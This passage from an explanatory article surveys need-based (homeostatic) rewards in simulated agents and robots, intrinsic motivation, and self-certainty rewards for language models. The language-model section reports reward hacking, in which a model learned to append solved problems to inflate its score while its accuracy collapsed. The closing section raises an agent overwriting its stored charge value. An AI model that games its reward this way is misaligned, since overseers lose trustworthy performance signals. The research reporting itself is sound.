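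The trained agents learned using Sarsa with a table of values. Agents that acted at random had a median life of no more than 25 steps. The trained agents lived longer, kept their charge near 60 and typically ate no poison. They still died eventually, because even a gap of 5 carries a risk of death of about 2.5 percent per step.

Survival is not hard in this world, because the food is about two moves away on average. Finding and eating it takes about three steps and gives the agent enough charge for five. The agent can meet fewer than 40,000 different situations, few enough to store in a table. Yoshida's 2018 paper extended the method to worlds with visual input, where a table would be far too large.

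### Learning to walk because of hunger

An agent on a grid has ready-made actions such as "move left". In 2021, Yoshida and colleagues instead trained agents that had to control the movements of a simulated body directly. They compared several need-based rewards and found that rewarding the fall in drive worked best.

This is probably because a reward based on the fall in drive is positive at the moment the agent eats, while a reward equal to minus the drive only becomes less negative. Comparing negative scores is even harder for an agent that hasn't yet learned to move its legs.

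*Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*, a longer 2024 study from the same group, extended the method to agents that receive both camera images and signals from their bodies. According to Yoshida and colleagues' 2025 review, these simulated agents learned whole-body movement as a side effect of regulating their internal states, because they had to move to reach food.

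*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) describes one such agent. It has a four-legged body with eight joints in a physics simulator, and it needs two nutrients, "red" and "blue". Ten balls of each kind lie in a walled arena. Every twentieth of a second, a neural network receives 27 numbers about the body's posture and joints, 40 about the distance to food in each direction, and the two nutrient levels. It then outputs a torque for each joint. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, trains the network by improving its policy in small steps.

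Each nutrient falls by 0.00015 per step, and a ball of food adds 0.1. The agent dies if either level moves more than 1 above or below its set point. It would starve in about five and a half minutes if it never ate, and it needs about 80 balls of each colour to survive a full 50-minute run.

The agent gets no reward for moving forward, so it has to discover that walking leads to food. The designers also subtracted small penalties for leaning away from an upright posture and for using torque. The reward from needs is 100 times the fall in the sum of the squared gaps, so when one nutrient has a gap of 0.1, a step without food lowers the reward by 0.003. With angles in radians, a lean of one radian (57 degrees) lowers it by 0.005. A mildly hungry agent therefore loses more reward by falling over than by going without food. The designers added the posture penalty by hand to make training easier.

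### Eating an unbalanced diet

Yoshida and Arikawa mainly asked whether such agents eat like animals over long periods. Biologists study how an animal eats by giving it a single food with the wrong mix of two nutrients. The animal has to eat too much of one nutrient, too little of the other, or a bit of both. Different species settle on different compromises.

Suppose the agent needs 10 units of each nutrient, and its only food contains two units of red for every unit of blue. The table shows how much the agent should eat with each of three kinds of body.

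| What the body does | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Uses each nutrient separately | 12 | 6 |
| Turns a surplus of one into the other | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Discards red and never runs short of it | 20 | 10 |

In the first row, the agent stops where the sum of the squared gaps is smallest, at 2² + 4² = 20. In the second, a surplus of one makes up for a shortage of the other, so only the total matters and the agent stops at a total of 20 units. In the third, it eats until it has enough blue. Biologists have observed all three patterns. Yoshida and colleagues reproduced them with the same reward and learner by changing only the simulated metabolism.

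Changing the importance weights also shifts the agent's diet. In the example, a weight of 4 on blue moves the first compromise from 12 and 6 to 15 and 7.5. All of these amounts follow from a few lines of arithmetic, so the experiment is weak evidence about why animals eat as they do. It is more useful to engineers, because an agent that learned to control eight joints from scratch still ended up with roughly the diet that its drive formula implies. A designer can therefore predict the long-term result without predicting the individual movements.

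### Finding food that moves

These agents stop learning once training ends. Later work has tried to make them more adaptable. It has also tied agents' needs to one another, as in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024).

In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, Yoshida (2025) gave an agent three levers, one of which supplied food nine times out of ten. The food had a 1 percent chance of moving on each step. The agent could pull a lever or rest. Its only need was energy, and its reward was the fall in a squared drive, minus a small penalty for pulling a lever. It died if its energy moved more than 1 unit from the set point. An agent that stayed at an empty lever would starve in about 20 steps. Pulling levers at random would supply an average of 0.036 units of energy per step, less than the 0.05 the agent used.

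Yoshida used PPO to train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, then froze the network and measured how long the agent lived. An agent that received only its energy level survived for long only when the food happened to stay at one lever. An agent that also received its own last action survived longer. When the food moved, it tried other levers until its energy rose again. This is meta-learning, because the trained network could use its memory to learn where the food was.

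The last action matters because the agent can't tell from a rise in energy alone which lever caused it. Showing the agent its last four energy readings instead of one also helped, since it takes at least two readings to calculate a change. A third agent received its last action and the reward as inputs, and it quickly learned to live for 2,000 steps, the longest a run could last. An agent with internal needs can therefore work out its reward from its energy readings, but it learns faster if the designer includes the reward in its inputs.

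### Acting before the need arises

An agent that maximises its return should also act on needs it doesn't have yet. Keramati and Gutkin tested this by simulating an experiment in which rats learned to expect an injection of alcohol. On each trial, the agent received a cue and either started a warming response or did nothing. An hour later, the program lowered the agent's temperature, whichever it had chosen. The reward for each choice was the discounted sum of the falls in drive over the next 24 hours.

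Over repeated trials, 500 simulated agents chose the warming response more and more often, and their temperature dropped less. When the program then gave the cue without the cooling, the response pushed their temperature above the set point, as it had in the rats. This overshoot shows that the agents were acting on a prediction, because a thermostat, which reacts only after the temperature has changed, would not have made the same mistake.

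Keramati and Gutkin specified the size and time course of the warming response, so their agents learned only whether to use it. Yoshida and colleagues present a related simulation in which the agent also had to learn when to use it. The agent could shiver before a bell, at the bell, or during the cold that followed. It learned to start shivering when the bell rang and not before, which kept its temperature near 35.5 degrees.

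Keramati and Gutkin attribute this kind of anticipation to reward, whereas other theories treat it as a reflex. This difference leads them to predict that an animal should also be able to learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth after a signal that cold is coming.

Stocking up is another form of anticipation. Suppose the robot's fan is ten steps from its charger, so a round trip takes 20 steps and uses 20 points of charge. Its drive is the squared gap between its charge and its set point of 80 percent, and for simplicity we ignore its temperature and the discount factor. If it leaves at 80 percent, its charge falls to 60, and the squared gaps add up to 2,870. If it first charges for two more steps and leaves at 90 percent, its charge falls only to 70, and the squared gaps add up to 795, including the two steps of overcharging. The robot should therefore charge past its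 set point, although this earns a negative reward at the time. A short-sighted robot with a discount factor of 0.5 would not, because the immediate penalty for overcharging would outweigh the later benefit.

In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control*, Ciceri, Kelemen and Sprekeler (2025) found that simulated foragers stocked up on one resource before looking for another when resources were far apart. The agents had a few simple routines, one for each need, and their internal state determined which routine was active. Instead of training the agents by reinforcement, Ciceri and colleagues calculated the best behaviour mathematically in one-dimensional worlds and searched for it with an evolutionary method in two-dimensional ones. Their results therefore show what a good learner should do, but it remains to be tested whether a reinforcement learner would find the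 same behaviour.

They also found that the best behaviour can change suddenly when a set point changes. For example, raising a robot's target charge by a few points could change the order in which it visits its resources, rather than just making it charge a little longer.

### Needs in physical robots

Physical robots learn slowly because every attempt takes real time. *Learning Behaviors by an Autonomous Social Robot with Motivations* describes how Castro-González, Malfaz and colleagues dealt with this in Maggie, a social robot at the Carlos III University of Madrid. Maggie had four needs: energy, fun, company and quiet. Its reward was the change in its "wellbeing", which fell as the needs grew. The laboratory contained a charging station, a music player and people. Dancing satisfied the need for fun, turning off the music satisfied the need for quiet, and a compliment or a stroke satisfied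 the need for company. An insult or a blow increased the need for company.

When fun was its most pressing need, the robot Maggie learned to go to the music player, turn it on and dance, a sequence nobody had programmed. To keep the problem small, the program learned separate values for each object, which left about 45 situations to learn instead of up to 120. Ordinary Q-learning then failed to find the sequence, because turning on the player leads to reward only through dancing, and dancing belonged to a different object, the music. Castro-González and colleagues solved this by also crediting each action with how much it improved the robot's prospects with all the other objects.

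During training, the robot Maggie chose its actions at random, and every so often the program set a rarely urgent need to its maximum so that Maggie would practise satisfying it. The program also tripled any positive reward that came from relieving the most urgent need. After 700 steps, a learner with tripled rewards gave going to the player a positive value, while one without them still gave it a negative value. But as with weights that change over time, the rewards for relieving a need then no longer cancel the penalties for letting it grow. A robot that kept learning this way could therefore gain reward by letting its needs build up and then relieving them.

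The Madrid group's later robot, Mini, keeps older adults company. In *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* (2024), Maroto-Gómez, Burguete-Alventosa and colleagues gave it simulated needs for food, water, sleep and entertainment. Users "feed" it tagged objects, such as a toy broccoli. The group tested the decision system in four simulated scenarios and in a case study on the robot itself. At every step, the robot picked the action that seemed best for reducing its deficits. Because these needs exist only in software, Mini would run just as well if nobody fed it. They serve to make its behaviour lifelike.

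Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, studied needs in a robot that did not learn at all. Their robot, a small humanoid called Nao, had to find red balls for energy and green balls for water. With both deficits at 20 out of 100, it would "die" in three minutes and 20 seconds if it consumed nothing. The designers wrote all its behaviours by hand, including wandering, approaching a ball and eating. The robot chose between food and drink by comparing two numbers:

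motivation = deficit + deficit × a × size of the ball in view

Here a is the level of a simulated pleasure hormone. Suppose the robot has a deficit of 40 in energy and 50 in water, and it has a red ball of size 0.5 in view. If a is 0, it looks for water, but if a is 1, its motivation to eat rises to 60 and it eats. The program released the hormone when the robot's condition began to improve, such as when it started a meal. This encouraged the robot to continue what it was doing, which should reduce the wasteful switching seen in robots that always serve their largest need.

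In Lewis and Cañamero's experiments, pleasure helped a robot stay alive, and so did extra pleasure unrelated to its needs. Pleasure changed how strongly the robot responded to what was in front of it, but the robot did not learn from it. The results therefore support giving robots needs, but they are not evidence for using needs as a reward.

Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi's 2024 preprint, *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis*, presents the closest physical counterpart to the four-legged simulations. Yoshida and colleagues' review cites this work as proof that the method is robust enough for real-world systems, but one robot is limited evidence for such a general claim, and Yoshida is the first author of both papers.

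### Would an ordinary task reward have done as well?

None of these experiments compares a need-based reward with a well-designed task reward for the same body, so none answers this question directly. They compared Yoshida's grid agent with random behaviour, the 2021 agents with agents trained on other need-based rewards, and Maggie with versions of itself that had less help.

In the smallest worlds, a simple task reward would probably have been enough. A designer could give the grid agent 1 point for every step it stays alive. Untrained agents die within a few dozen steps, so they would soon learn what kills them. Maggie's designers decided that dancing relieves boredom, and rewarding the robot for dancing when it was bored would have taught it the same sequence.

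The four-legged agent is a harder case because it takes more than 6,000 steps to starve. With gamma at 0.99, a reward that far away is worth practically nothing, so a point for every step alive would teach the agent very little about its first meals. A point for every meal would come soon enough to learn from, but it would also encourage the agent to overeat, which can kill it. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the value of a meal depend on how hungry the agent is, which would make the reward need-based.

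Most engineers want a robot to do a job as well as look after itself. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, combine the two. Their simulated agents, which could represent drones in a disaster area, search for a hidden target among obstacles and in places without GPS. The program subtracts a penalty from the task reward, and this penalty grows as the battery and the remaining mission time move out of their proper range. An agent that is running low on either therefore has more reason to avoid detours. The program caps the penalty and subtracts it from the reward instead of multiplying the two, so that an urgent need cannot make learning unstable.

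These agents learned faster and navigated more safely than standard reinforcement learners. But they also had a planner and a system that learned to approach or avoid places based on radio signals, and Shan and colleagues attribute both improvements mainly to the radio signals. Finding out what the needs contributed would require training the same agents with the battery and time penalty switched off.

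## How do need-based rewards relate to intrinsic motivation?

Whether a need-based reward counts as intrinsic depends on whether the term refers to the reward's source or its purpose. For example, a simulated drone might give itself less reward when its battery runs low. Many engineers would call this reward intrinsic because the drone computes it, but many psychologists would call it extrinsic because the drone recharges to get a fuller battery, not for the sake of recharging.

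| | Reward for upkeep | Reward for knowledge or skill |
|---|---|---|
| The agent computes it | A robot rewards itself for a fuller battery | A robot rewards itself for better predictions |
| Someone else supplies it | An operator rewards the robot for plugging in | A teacher rewards the robot for naming a new object |

A need-based reward belongs in the top left cell because its location is intrinsic but its purpose is extrinsic. Location is the weaker test, since by that test every reward an animal receives is intrinsic, even the reward from a pat on the head. Barto adds that curiosity usually depends on the outside world too, because something in it has to be new or surprising.

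### Why curiosity did not fit Hull's theory

The distinction by purpose grew out of experiments that Hull's theory could not easily explain. According to Barto, hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle, which they learned to unlatch over many hours without food or water as a reward.

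Hull's followers could reply that exploring had become a secondary reward because it had led to food in the past. But children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. A secondary reward also loses its effect if the primary reward stops following it, whereas exploring stays appealing even when it doesn't lead to food.

Others kept drive reduction and added new drives, such as a drive to explore or to manipulate objects. Robert White argued in 1959 that this would change the idea of a drive beyond recognition. No bodily tissue lacks anything when an animal is curious. Exploration tapers off gradually, without the clear end point that eating has. An exploring animal also seeks novelty, which seems to increase the drive, but in Hull's theory only a decrease is rewarding. If exploring did reduce the drive, the result would be boredom,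 which is hardly rewarding. White proposed a separate motive to deal effectively with the environment, which acts when no bodily need is urgent and makes the animal competent.

Later definitions for engineers keep White's division. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan (2007), in *What Is Intrinsic Motivation?*, count a reward as intrinsic if it depends on how pieces of information relate to each other, such as how far an observation departs from a prediction, whatever the information is about. Gianluca Baldassarre (2011), in *What Are Intrinsic Motivations?*, classifies a motivation as extrinsic if its reward mechanism monitors the state of the body and intrinsic if it monitors the growth of knowledge and skill. A reward based on battery charge is extrinsic under both definitions.

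### Rewards for knowledge and control

Four such rewards are common in reinforcement learning. Suppose the robot watches a light and predicts, with a number from 0 to 1, whether it will be on (1) or off (0) at the next step. The simplest reward for curiosity is the prediction error:

reward = (what happens − what the agent predicted)²

If the robot first predicts 0.5 for a light that is always on, and each look halves its remaining error, its rewards are 0.25, 0.06, 0.02 and so on. With gamma at 0.9, the return is about 0.32. If a faulty light flickers at random, the robot has nothing to learn from it. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which earns 0.25 at every step, for a return of 2.5. The robot therefore does best to keep watching the faulty light.

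Learning progress avoids this by rewarding the improvement:

reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

The prediction error for the faulty light stays at 0.25, so the agent earns no reward there. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 1991 that an agent should be rewarded for improving its predictions rather than for being correct.

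The formula for learning progress has the same form as drive reduction, with the prediction error as the drive and zero as the set point. If the program compares errors for the same things before and after learning, the rewards cancel in the same way, so the return cannot exceed the starting error. But knowledge doesn't drain as a battery does, so once the robot can predict the steady light, it earns no more reward from that light unless it forgets or the light changes.

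Count-based novelty ignores predictions and rewards rarely visited places:

reward = 1 / √(number of visits so far)

The agent receives a reward of 1 for its first visit to a place, 0.5 for its fourth and 0.1 for its hundredth. The reward never reaches zero, and the first hundred visits add up to 18.6 before discounting.

Empowerment rewards the agent for being in a position to affect what happens next:

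reward = the largest possible mutual information between the next action and the next state

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another, in this case how much knowing the next state tells you about the action. If actions have no random effects, this equals log₂ of the number of next states the agent can choose between. A robot that can stay put or move in four directions has 5 choices on an open floor, or 2.32 bits. In a corner it has 3 choices, or 1.58 bits, and with a flat battery it has only 1, or 0 bits. Empowerment therefore rewards the robot for keeping some charge even without a built-in need for charge, though it would not by itself favour 80 percent charge over 30 percent.

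| Reward | Does it fade? | Does it come back? | Highest possible return if gamma is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction | Yes, when the need is met | Yes, as the need grows | The starting drive |
| Prediction error | Only for what the agent can learn to predict | When the world changes | 10 times the largest squared error |
| Learning progress | Yes, as learning finishes | When the world changes or the agent forgets | The starting error |
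| Count-based novelty | Yes, but never to zero | In places with fewer visits | 10, if every place is new |
| Empowerment | No | It never left | 10 × log₂ of the number of actions |

Drive reduction is the only one of the five that can penalise an agent for getting too much of something. Count-based novelty, for example, always rewards the agent for reaching a new place.

Researchers also disagree about what curiosity is for. According to Barto, Schmidhuber sees its sole purpose as building a model that predicts the world accurately. Barto thinks prediction matters because it helps an agent control what happens to it, as when people cancel a picnic because rain is forecast. He thinks a robot should learn a set of reusable skills, and that accurate predictions are useful where those skills depend on them.

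### Curiosity as a need that refills

An engineer can still build curiosity as a need by giving the robot an internal variable for stimulation, which has a set point of 1 and falls by 0.1 per step. Each time the robot visits a place, the variable rises by that place's novelty, 1/√(visits). The drive is the gap between the variable and its set point, so if stimulation is at 0.5, the drive is also 0.5.

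| The robot looks at | Novelty | Stimulation afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corridor, for the 100th time | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A room, for the 4th time | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A room, for the first time | 1 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The robot chooses the partly familiar room because the new one would push its stimulation above the set point. After many visits, the familiar room provides little stimulation, so the robot has to find something newer. If it stops exploring, its stimulation falls and the need returns.

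This resembles what psychologists call optimal level theories, in which animals prefer situations a little more complex than they are used to. Barto describes a 1957 experiment by Dember, Earl and Paradise, who put rats in a figure-eight runway. One loop's walls had horizontal stripes, which look nearly constant to a running rat, and the other's had vertical stripes, which keep changing. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, but rats that began with the vertical stripes rarely switched. When rats chose between horizontal stripes and plain walls, their preferences moved towards the stripes. On this theory, experience raises the level of complexity that an animal prefers. In the robot, that level would be a set point that rises as the robot learns.

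The model also resolves White's paradox about boredom by treating the drive as a lack of stimulation, so boredom is a high drive and novelty reduces it. White's objection about tissue doesn't matter to an engineer, since a robot's need for battery charge doesn't involve tissue either. But a need for stimulation doesn't guarantee competence, because a flickering screen that never repeats a pattern could satisfy it as effectively as learning a useful skill. A designer who wants the robot to learn should make the need depend on learning progress instead of novelty.

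Barto has a broader objection to building an agent around set points. A search for a particular website ends when you find it, but a search for the best wine continues until you have tasted them all. Barto considers the second kind of search essential for an agent whose abilities should keep growing, and cites Harry Klopf, who argued in 1972 that maximising, not equilibrium, is the primary goal of more advanced organisms. An agent whose needs grow never stops completely, but it has no reason to do more than those needs require. If a designer weights a robot's need for learning progress below its bodily needs, the robot will mostly learn when it is charged and cool, much as White described. How much it learns will depend on how fast the need for learning progress grows.

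### How evolution might choose a reward

Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010) ask which reward a designer, or evolution, should give a learner. They separate the agent's reward from its fitness, a score that the agent never receives. An animal's fitness is its reproductive success, and a robot's could be the number of parcels it sorts. The best reward is the one that leads the learner to the highest average fitness across the environments it may face.

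Barto and colleagues describe a test of this idea in a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms. Boxes stand in two of the four corners, which gives six possible layouts. The agent can move, open a box or eat. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats on the step right after opening it. At each step, an open box has a 10 percent chance of closing. Eating adds 1 to the agent's fitness and makes it full for one step. It is hungry the rest of the time.

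The learner used ordinary Q-learning with gamma set to 0.99. Barto and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and box positions. Some were fitness-based, meaning they depended only on whether the agent had just eaten. In one condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half. The table shows the best reward functions.

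| State | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
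| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward favours opening boxes, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. When food came late, this reward made the agent "play" with the boxes for the first 10,000 steps. It learned where they were and how to open them, so it could eat as soon as food appeared. The agent also learned to run back and forth between the two boxes and eat from both. An agent with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close, which takes 10 steps on average. Walking to the other box usually takes fewer steps.

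The fitness-based rewards were among the 54,000 candidates, so the overall winner could hardly have scored worse than they did. The agents' behaviour is more informative because it shows what the extra rewards were for. Agents trained on some other rewards kept both boxes open even more often but spent less time eating, so a reward for playing can also be too large.

Even the best fitness-based reward differs from fitness by subtracting a little at every hungry step, much like a reward of minus the drive. An agent that received 0 when hungry did far worse. Barto and colleagues suggest that the small penalty for hunger leads the agent to try new actions. The agent's predictions start near 0. With a reward of −0.01 per hungry step and a gamma of 0.99, staying hungry forever gives a return of −1, so the predictions for actions it has tried without success sink below those for untried actions,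 which it then prefers.

The best reward differs from fitness because the learner has only one life in which to learn and explores imperfectly. An agent that already knew how to achieve the highest fitness would need no help from its reward. The reward can encode that food comes from opening boxes, which is true in every layout, and leave the learner to find out where the boxes are in its own layout.

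The same reasoning applies to a robot's needs. Before a trip to the distant fan, the robot described earlier should charge past its set point of 80 percent, but a short-sighted learner won't. If the designer raises the learner's set point to 90, it will charge past 80, and its battery will stay closer to 80 over the whole trip. The best set point for this learner therefore differs from the best charge for the battery, though a more far-sighted learner would do better with the true set point of 80. The best importance weights also depend on the learner and its environment, so a designer who changes the learning algorithm or the building should search for needs and weights again.

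On this account, intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly and reliably the rewarded behavior contributes to fitness. Eating contributes directly, while opening an empty box contributes much later and less surely. Barto compares extrinsic rewards to applied research and intrinsic rewards to basic research, which also produces benefits, but less directly and with less certainty. A need for charge would be near the extrinsic end and curiosity near the intrinsic end, regardless of where the program computes them.

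### Language models that reward their own confidence

Research on language models uses "intrinsic" mainly for location. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and for each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Engineers often train such models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, which requires someone to supply the answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced that reward with the model's own confidence, which they call self-certainty:

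self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of −(1/V) × [ln(V × p₁) + ln(V × p₂) + … + ln(V × p_V)]

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and p₁ to p_V are their probabilities at that position. The formula measures how far the probabilities are from being equal. The table applies it to a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Probability of the favourite token | Probability of each other token | Self-certainty |
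|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 2.08 |
| 0.9997 | 0.0001 | 5.52 |

For each problem, the model wrote seven answers. The program compared each answer's self-certainty with the average of the seven, then made the more confident answers more likely. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model trained on 7,500 mathematics problems.

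| Test | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics and better in programming, which was not part of the training. Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring answers with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the scorer changed along with the model, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the scorer prevents the model from exploiting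 the reward.

Later experiments showed that a changing scorer is not enough to keep a model improving. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with self-certainty as the reward, and all three improved at first and then got worse. In one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy on test problems fell from 73.43 percent to zero.

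He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with five rewards that models derive from their own outputs. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each added token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and with majority voting, which rewards the model for giving its most frequent answer.

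He and colleagues explain the pattern with a calculation for majority voting. If p is the probability of the most common answer, the best policy for this reward changes it to

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β at 1, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't contain the correct answer, so a wrong answer that starts at 0.6 rises just as fast.

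They also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with a related confidence reward. For 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in its first answer, right or wrong. The model switched from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. Yet training on problems where the model's favoured answers were mostly wrong corrected its answers to two problems it had not trained on. A confidence reward can therefore guide a model where confidence matches correctness. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives a similar condition for rewards based on low uncertainty, and adds that the model must already assign good solutions a useful share of its probability. In writing, where there is no single correct answer, *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) warns that confidence rewards push models towards formulaic text.

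Lu and colleagues constructed a small example of how early gains in accuracy can mislead. A model chooses between three answers with probabilities of 80, 19 and 1 percent. Only the second is correct, but the third leads to the most confident text and the first to the least confident. Training on self-certainty initially moves probability from the first answer to the other two, so the chance of a correct answer rises to 51.5 percent. Probability then shifts to the third answer, and the chance of a correct answer falls towards zero while self-certainty grows without limit.

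### What a set point would change

Self-certainty has no set point, so a model that is already 99.97 percent sure of a token still gains by becoming surer, whereas a robot at its target charge loses reward if it keeps charging. Comparing answers within each group adds to this incentive, because the comparison depends only on relative differences. If a model wrote two answers, with self-certainties of 61.50 and 61.54, the second would get the same boost as if the scores had been 20 and 60. The same comparison would weaken a real drive, because near the set point it would magnify tiny differences between needs.

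One of Lu and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing a ceiling on self-certainty. They excluded answers with a self-certainty above 56 from training. They chose this limit from the values at which an earlier run had started to decline. Final accuracy was 64.3 percent with the limit and 62.7 percent without it. The gain is small, but excluding an answer is milder than penalising it for overshooting, as a drive would.

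A ceiling can limit how far training pushes the model's confidence, but it can't make a confident answer correct. Self-certainty is an estimate of correctness, and nothing in training checks it against the facts. The model is like the robot that adds to its recorded charge whenever a dead socket clicks and never reads its gauge. Self-certainty is also easier to change than a battery's charge, because training directly changes the probabilities used to compute it, whereas the robot has to drive to a charger.

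Lu and colleagues' own method, SIF, makes the reward harder to earn. It ranks the tokens in each answer by self-certainty, divides the ranking into ten sections, and compares the answers section by section. One answer beats another if it has higher self-certainty in at least eight sections, and it gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other answers in its group. The program ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens and groups in which all answers get the same reward. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over 12 mathematics and science tests.

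| Model | Before training | Self-certainty, at its best | SIF, at the end | Correct answers, at its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.68 | 24.91 | 26.17 | 27.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.02 | 34.48 | 39.19 | 36.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.18 | 43.46 | 45.29 | 43.81 |

At the end of training, SIF did better than plain self-certainty had at its peak, and on two models it even beat training with correct answers. But accuracy on the training problems fell from 75.2 to 71.1 percent between the middle and the end of one run. The runs lasted only 115 steps, whereas the most stable settings in He et al. collapsed at around 1,000, so SIF may delay the decline without preventing it.

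He et al. consider outside checks, such as running a program to see whether it works, more promising for long training. Like the robot's gauge, these checks don't depend on how confident the model is.

### Proposals for AI systems with internal states

In *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2026), Lee, Oh and colleagues propose giving AI systems internal states closer to those of a body. They call this interoceptive AI, after interoception, the sensing of conditions inside the body. A designer first separates internal variables from external ones, so that each set changes by its own rules. The two sets then affect each other only through limited channels, as air temperature affects body temperature through the skin. Finally, the designer bases the main reward on the internal variables.

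Lee and colleagues argue that an agent's internal states should also change how it learns and decides, as hormones and other chemical signals do in animals. For example, a hungry agent might return to food it knows, while a full one explores. They argue that this could help agents decide when to explore and help them learn new things without overwriting old ones. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a press release about the work, gives the example of a robot that learns to put less strain on a damaged part and to avoid routes where it has collided before.

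To test these proposals, the group built *EVAAA*, which they presented at a conference in 2025. It is a three-dimensional virtual world with predators, obstacles, changing temperatures, and day and night. Agents have to regulate food, water, body temperature and damage, and the designers test them in situations outside their training. Showing that internal states help would require comparing agents that use them as Lee and colleagues propose with agents that receive the same variables only as inputs and rewards. The researchers also caution that regulating an internal state is not evidence of consciousness, since robots already monitor their batteries without any sign of experiencing them.

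Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes a similar design and gives a formula for combining needs with a job:

reward = task reward − λ × (weighted sum of penalties for internal variables outside their proper ranges)

Here λ sets how much upkeep counts against the task. Each variable has a range instead of a single set point, and the designer can penalise high values differently from low ones. Candia-Rivera suggests that, with this formula, success at the task may be unable to make up for severe internal instability, but subtraction alone doesn't guarantee that. If λ is 0.5 and the penalties add up to 10, delivering an urgent parcel worth 6 still leaves the robot with a reward of 1. To guarantee it, the penalties would have to grow without limit near the edge of the range, or the program would have to forbid certain states.

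The framework also lets the agent's internal state control how randomly it acts. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(action value/τ), where τ depends on its internal state. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, the agent picks the better one 73 percent of the time when τ is 1 and 98 percent when τ is 0.25. Candia-Rivera allows for either lowering τ in a crisis, so that the agent acts cautiously, or raising it, so that the agent searches more widely. Either can make sense, depending on whether the agent knows where to find what it needs, but the formula doesn't determine which to use.

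Candia-Rivera distinguishes need-based systems from intrinsic motivation and describes rewards for curiosity and novelty as "externally computed signals". This reverses the usual labels. In the same framework, however, uncertainty and prediction errors can count as internal variables if they help regulate the agent's behaviour. A need to keep uncertainty within a range would then be both interoceptive and a form of curiosity.

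Neither proposal settles how to set λ. A designer could search for its value in the same way as for any other part of the reward, counting damage to the robot in the fitness score.

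## Can an agent satisfy its drives without doing its task?

The robot has to reach a charger to reduce its drive to recharge. If its program also let it overwrite the number that stores its charge, it could bring that drive to zero without moving and keep it low while its battery went flat. Shortcuts like this are possible with almost any reward and take several forms.

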